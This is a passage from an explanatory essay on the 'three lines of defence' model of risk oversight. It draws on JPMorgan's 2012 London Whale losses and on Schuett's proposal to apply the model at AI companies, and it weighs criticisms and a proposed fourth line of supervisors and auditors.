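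JPMorgan Chase's "London Whale" losses of 2012 are an unusually good test of the three checks because investigators obtained emails and recorded phone calls from the weeks when the bank approved the model at issue. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, is the fullest public account used here and also quotes the bank's own task force report.

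The bank's Chief Investment Office managed about $350 billion of surplus deposits. Its London traders built up enormous positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts, and lost at least $6.2 billion.

One limit on the traders applied to their value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day. The bank expected losses to exceed the estimate on about five trading days in every 100. The VaR limit was $95 million for the office and $125 million for the whole bank.

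On January 16, 2012, the office exceeded its limit and pushed the whole bank over its own limit for four days. The office's staff were already working on a new VaR model that would produce a lower figure. On January 23 the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, temporarily raised the bank's limit to $140 million. A week later the bank approved the new model, which cut the office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million without any change in its positions.

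Nobody acted on a recommendation to lower the office's limit to $70 million at the same time. The portfolio's face value, after offsetting opposite positions, grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March. The old model would have shown the office over its limit throughout.

#### Did the builders overlook or excuse errors?

Patrick Hagan, the analyst who designed the new VaR model, had never designed one before. He built it in about two months under pressure from his supervisor, Javier Martin-Artajo, who also oversaw the traders whose risk it would measure. In his paper on the underlying method, Hagan called it conservative and expected it to produce higher figures. When the figures came out lower, he didn't know exactly why, because he had never fully understood the old model. He also ran the new model himself, typing data into spreadsheets for hours, and didn't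 detect the faulty results until April or May.

An email from December 2011 clearly shows the traders' motive. Martin-Artajo planned to cut $13 billion from the office's risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank must hold. More than half of the cut was to come from changing models.

But the traders had a real argument that the old model was too cautious. According to Hagan, losses had not exceeded its estimate on any day in the previous year, when the bank should have expected 12 or 13 such days. If each day were independent, the chance of seeing none with a correct model would be less than 1 in 300,000. This was a good reason to replace the old model, but not evidence that Hagan's model was right.

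#### Did separate reviewers see more?

The Model Review Group, part of the bank's risk division, saw some of the errors. It noticed that the calculation depended on manual work in spreadsheets, called it "error prone", and asked for plans to fix the problems it had found. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes the company's description of staff copying and pasting data from one spreadsheet to another.

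It missed other faults in the model, including a component that nobody had tested or approved and some calculation errors. The company's task force thought one of the errors had probably halved the model's measure of volatility.

A proper trial would very likely have exposed an error of that size. The bank normally ran a new model beside the old one for several months. If daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution and a model reports half the correct VaR, losses will exceed its estimate on about 21% of days instead of 5%. Over 60 trading days, reviewers would expect about 12 such losses instead of three. But the group never compared the two models' figures, and it did only limited testing against past results because the office lacked the data for more.

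The comprehensive risk measure, which a central team of analysts ran, gave a much better warning. It estimates how much a portfolio could lose over a year in very bad markets. It came to $6.3 billion for the positions held on February 22, about double the January figure. Peter Weiland, the office's chief market risk officer, wrote that the numbers looked "like garbage". C.S. Venkatakrishnan, who ran the bank's model risk group, replied that a $33 billion increase in the traders' positions entirely explained the rise. The traders added to their positions in the second half of March.

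The measure describes an extreme year and is not a forecast, so it was partly a coincidence that the final loss was close to $6.3 billion. Still, it showed that the growing positions were dangerous, while the new VaR model showed no problem. The two measures had different time horizons and assumed different market conditions, so they were less likely to be wrong at the same time.

The reviewers' closeness to the traders also mattered. Weiland worked in the Chief Investment Office, as did Keith Stephan, its chief market risk officer in London. Stephan had designed the old VaR model. Although someone in his job should have been challenging the new model, its documentation named him as a joint author, and in January he urged colleagues to wait for its approval instead of cutting positions.

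#### Could the reviewers stop the model?

The bank's rules required its model review group to approve every VaR model, but Martin-Artajo told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The company's task force found some evidence that the group sped up its review in response, and thought this may have made it more willing to overlook flaws. Three days before approval, a member of the model risk group emailed Weiland that if the January tests looked all right, they should start using the model before the review was complete. Nobody set deadlines for the promised repairs or finished them.

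The OCC, which supervised the bank, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that without the hurried approval the traders would have had to reduce their risk. That may be too confident, because the bank had just raised a limit that the traders had exceeded, and Dimon said he could normally make such a decision in "seconds" on his risk staff's recommendation. If the reviewers had refused the model, the traders' office might have asked for another increase. Even then, a senior person would have had to approve a much larger risk figure, week after week.

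The case strongly supports the first premise and partly supports the second, while the third was true formally but not in practice. The US guidance of April 2011, which called for effective challenge, had been in place for nine months when the bank approved the model.

### Schuett's case for AI companies

AI companies have less experience with formal risk management than banks do. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how AI companies could adopt the three lines and why this might reduce harm to the public.

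In Schuett's version, the first line is the managers who lead research projects or products, and responsibility extends up to an executive. The other two lines are much the same as at a bank. When Schuett wrote, the large technology companies had internal auditors who mostly neglected AI's effects on society, and smaller research labs usually had no internal auditors.

Schuett first argues that the three lines can uncover risks that nobody is managing. At the bank, for instance, the data scientists might assume that the supplier of the customer-service agent's language model has tested it for discrimination, while the compliance officers assume that the data scientists have. Such gaps may be rare or minor. In response, Schuett points to the many entries in a public database of AI incidents, some severe, but admits that there are no public data on how many resulted from a gap in responsibility.

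The second argument is that internal auditors can find safeguards that exist but don't work, such as a publication policy that researchers can easily get round. Schuett considers this one of the best reasons to adopt the three lines, and the London Whale case supports his view. In February 2012, an internal auditor who knew nothing about derivatives could have found that nobody had made the repairs the Model Review Group wanted.

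Third, directors work part-time and depend on executives for their information, so they need someone inside the company who doesn't answer to those executives. Schuett thinks outside auditors can supplement internal ones but not replace them, because they often lack context and see the company only at certain times. This seems right, but better information helps a board only if its members ask questions about it. Dimon received emails saying that a new model was about to cut the office's VaR by 44%, and he approved the higher limit anyway.

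Schuett's advice on staffing the second line is more doubtful. The paper recommends against giving second-line duties to technical safety or ethics teams, partly because they rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk. But at a company that builds language models, they may be the only people outside the project who can judge how good a safety test was, rather than just check that it took place, as a lawyer could.

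### Criticisms of the three lines

#### Blurred responsibility

When several people have to approve a model, each can blame the others. In *Changing banking for good* (2013), the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a British inquiry into banks' conduct, accused senior bankers of "hiding behind collective decision-making". It found that this defence usually prevented regulators from punishing anyone.

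The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards wanted each key responsibility at a bank to belong to a named senior person, who would remain responsible even after delegating the work or sharing the decision. The Bank of England supported this in its *BoE response to final report of Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards*, quoting the Commission's warning that "responsibility that is too thinly diffused can be too readily disowned".

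At JPMorgan, Hagan built the VaR model, the office's risk staff promoted it, and the review group approved it with conditions that nobody enforced. Making one person responsible for the whole model might have helped. This would fit the three lines, which already make the first line responsible for managing a risk. Problems arise when a model's owner thinks the validators took over that responsibility by approving the model.

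#### False assurance

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards also described "Potemkin villages", controls that gave the appearance of oversight without the reality. A control that does nothing can be worse than no control if people take bigger risks because of it.

One worry is that checkers relax because they know others will check too. They would probably have to relax a great deal before three checks became worse than one. If one careful check misses 20% of defects, three independent careless checks together miss more only if each misses more than 58%. Shared assumptions are a bigger danger, such as when all three reviewers believe that somebody else has looked at the training data.

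Validation can also increase expected losses by increasing exposure. If it halves the chance of a serious fault but leads the bank to lend three times as much, the expected loss from such faults rises by half. Something like this happened at JPMorgan, where traders used the room that the approved model gave them under their limit.

Reviewers can ask questions and still provide false assurance. Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in *The “four lines of defence model” for financial institutions*, report that control staff at Société Générale asked several times about Jérôme Kerviel's unauthorised trades but accepted his untruthful answers. He kept the positions for more than a year. Arndorfer and Minto blame a lack of skill in the second line, which is hard to fix while first-line jobs are more senior and better paid.

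#### Cost

Reviewers are expensive and slow things down. Risk.net's *The three lines of defence* reports banks' complaints that putting risk controllers into the first line was costly and left it top-heavy. Many banks, including HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Santander, have since revised their arrangements, some by adding intermediate lines.

Whether a review is worth its cost depends mostly on how much money the model's decisions involve. Suppose validating the loan model takes $150,000 of staff time and has a 10% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise raise the default rate by one percentage point. On $800 million of lending, that fault would put $8 million of loans into default, so the review saves an expected $800,000 before recoveries. For a model that covers only $10 million of lending, the same review would save an expected $10,000. Cost is therefore a good reason to do less review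 of small models, but not to skip it for large ones.

#### Thin evidence

Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines reduce risk. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those familiar with the scheme said their organisation followed it. This doesn't show that the scheme works, because companies may have copied one another or done what regulators recommended.

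The closest evidence covers only parts of the scheme. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units, but the study was small and measured impressions. A study of Denmark's 500 largest companies linked first-line and second-line practices with better financial performance, though this may be because profitable companies can afford more risk staff.

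Some organisational changes can be tested in randomised trials, although Schuett suggests that evidence is scarce partly because such trials aren't feasible. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat randomised who chose and paid the auditor, which is a large part of what independence means. A bank could run a smaller trial by planting faults in copies of its models and randomly assigning each copy to its builders or to separate validators. If validators caught 80% of the faults and builders 50%, about 36 faults in each group would usually be enough to show the difference. The trial would test whether separate validators find more faults, but not whether anyone acts on their findings.

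### Supervisors and external auditors as a fourth line

Arndorfer and Minto respond to the weaknesses of the three lines by proposing a fourth, made up of bank supervisors and external auditors, even though both remain outside the bank. Internal auditors, external auditors and supervisors would exchange information regularly. Supervisors would learn from the auditors' work inside the bank, and external auditors might learn things from supervisors that help them do their own work.

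They also recognise that more communication could backfire. People may change what they write down if they know more people will read it, and one bank's auditors could reveal confidential information about another bank. Their proposal therefore needs rules on who may see what.

A fourth line reduces shared blind spots only if it uses different evidence. JPMorgan sent the OCC copies of its internal emails about the new VaR model, and the OCC asked no questions when the bank approved it in January. After the losses, OCC examiners studied the bank's VaR models and called its management of them "an unsafe and unsound banking practice". They evidently had the skill to find the problem, but at the time of the approval they had only the bank's description of the model, and they didn't test it.

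Supervisors can see how other banks measure similar risks, which nobody inside a bank can do. An examiner who knows that three lenders with similar customers expect a 9% default rate has good reason to question a fourth that expects 6%. But a bank that counts its supervisor as a line of defence may start to treat the supervisor's silence as approval.

### Rigour, structure and reliance on internal auditors

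A second Risk.net article, also called *The three lines of defence*, argues that effective risk management matters more than the organisation chart. The April 2026 US guidance likewise puts rigour above structure.

The London Whale case partly supports this. JPMorgan's Model Review Group was in the right department, so an inspector who looked only at the organisation chart would have approved. The review lacked a comparison of the old and new models, adequate testing and completed repairs. But the work was poor partly because people who stood to gain pressed for a quick answer, and separation is supposed to protect reviewers from that pressure. A small bank may manage without a separate department if its one reviewer is stubborn and the chief executive listens, but few banks should count on that.

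Rigour is also much harder to inspect than structure. A supervisor can read an organisation chart in minutes, but to judge a validation they have to find out what the reviewers tested and what happened to their objections. Supervisors who care more about rigour therefore need to examine more of the work themselves or trust someone else to do it.

In March 2026, a few weeks before the new guidance, *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* (Xiao, 2026) reported risk managers' warning that the United States was replacing supervisors with auditors. They feared that this could compromise the auditors' independence. It might do so by giving managers more reason to pressure an internal auditor whose report will also decide what the supervisor thinks.

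Arndorfer and Minto note that in 2013 the Federal Reserve was already encouraging examiners to rely on internal auditors' work while adding their own monitoring. How many more faults this misses depends on whether the examiners still check for themselves. If internal auditors miss 20% of serious faults and examiners independently miss 20%, together they miss 4%. If the examiners only read the auditors' report, together they miss 20%.

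Audit also depends on auditors knowing enough and looking in the right places. According to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a committee of the bank's board recommended after the losses that internal audit hire people with suitable risk expertise and examine the risk management function more systematically. An examiner who relied on that department in January 2012 might well have learned nothing about the new VaR model.
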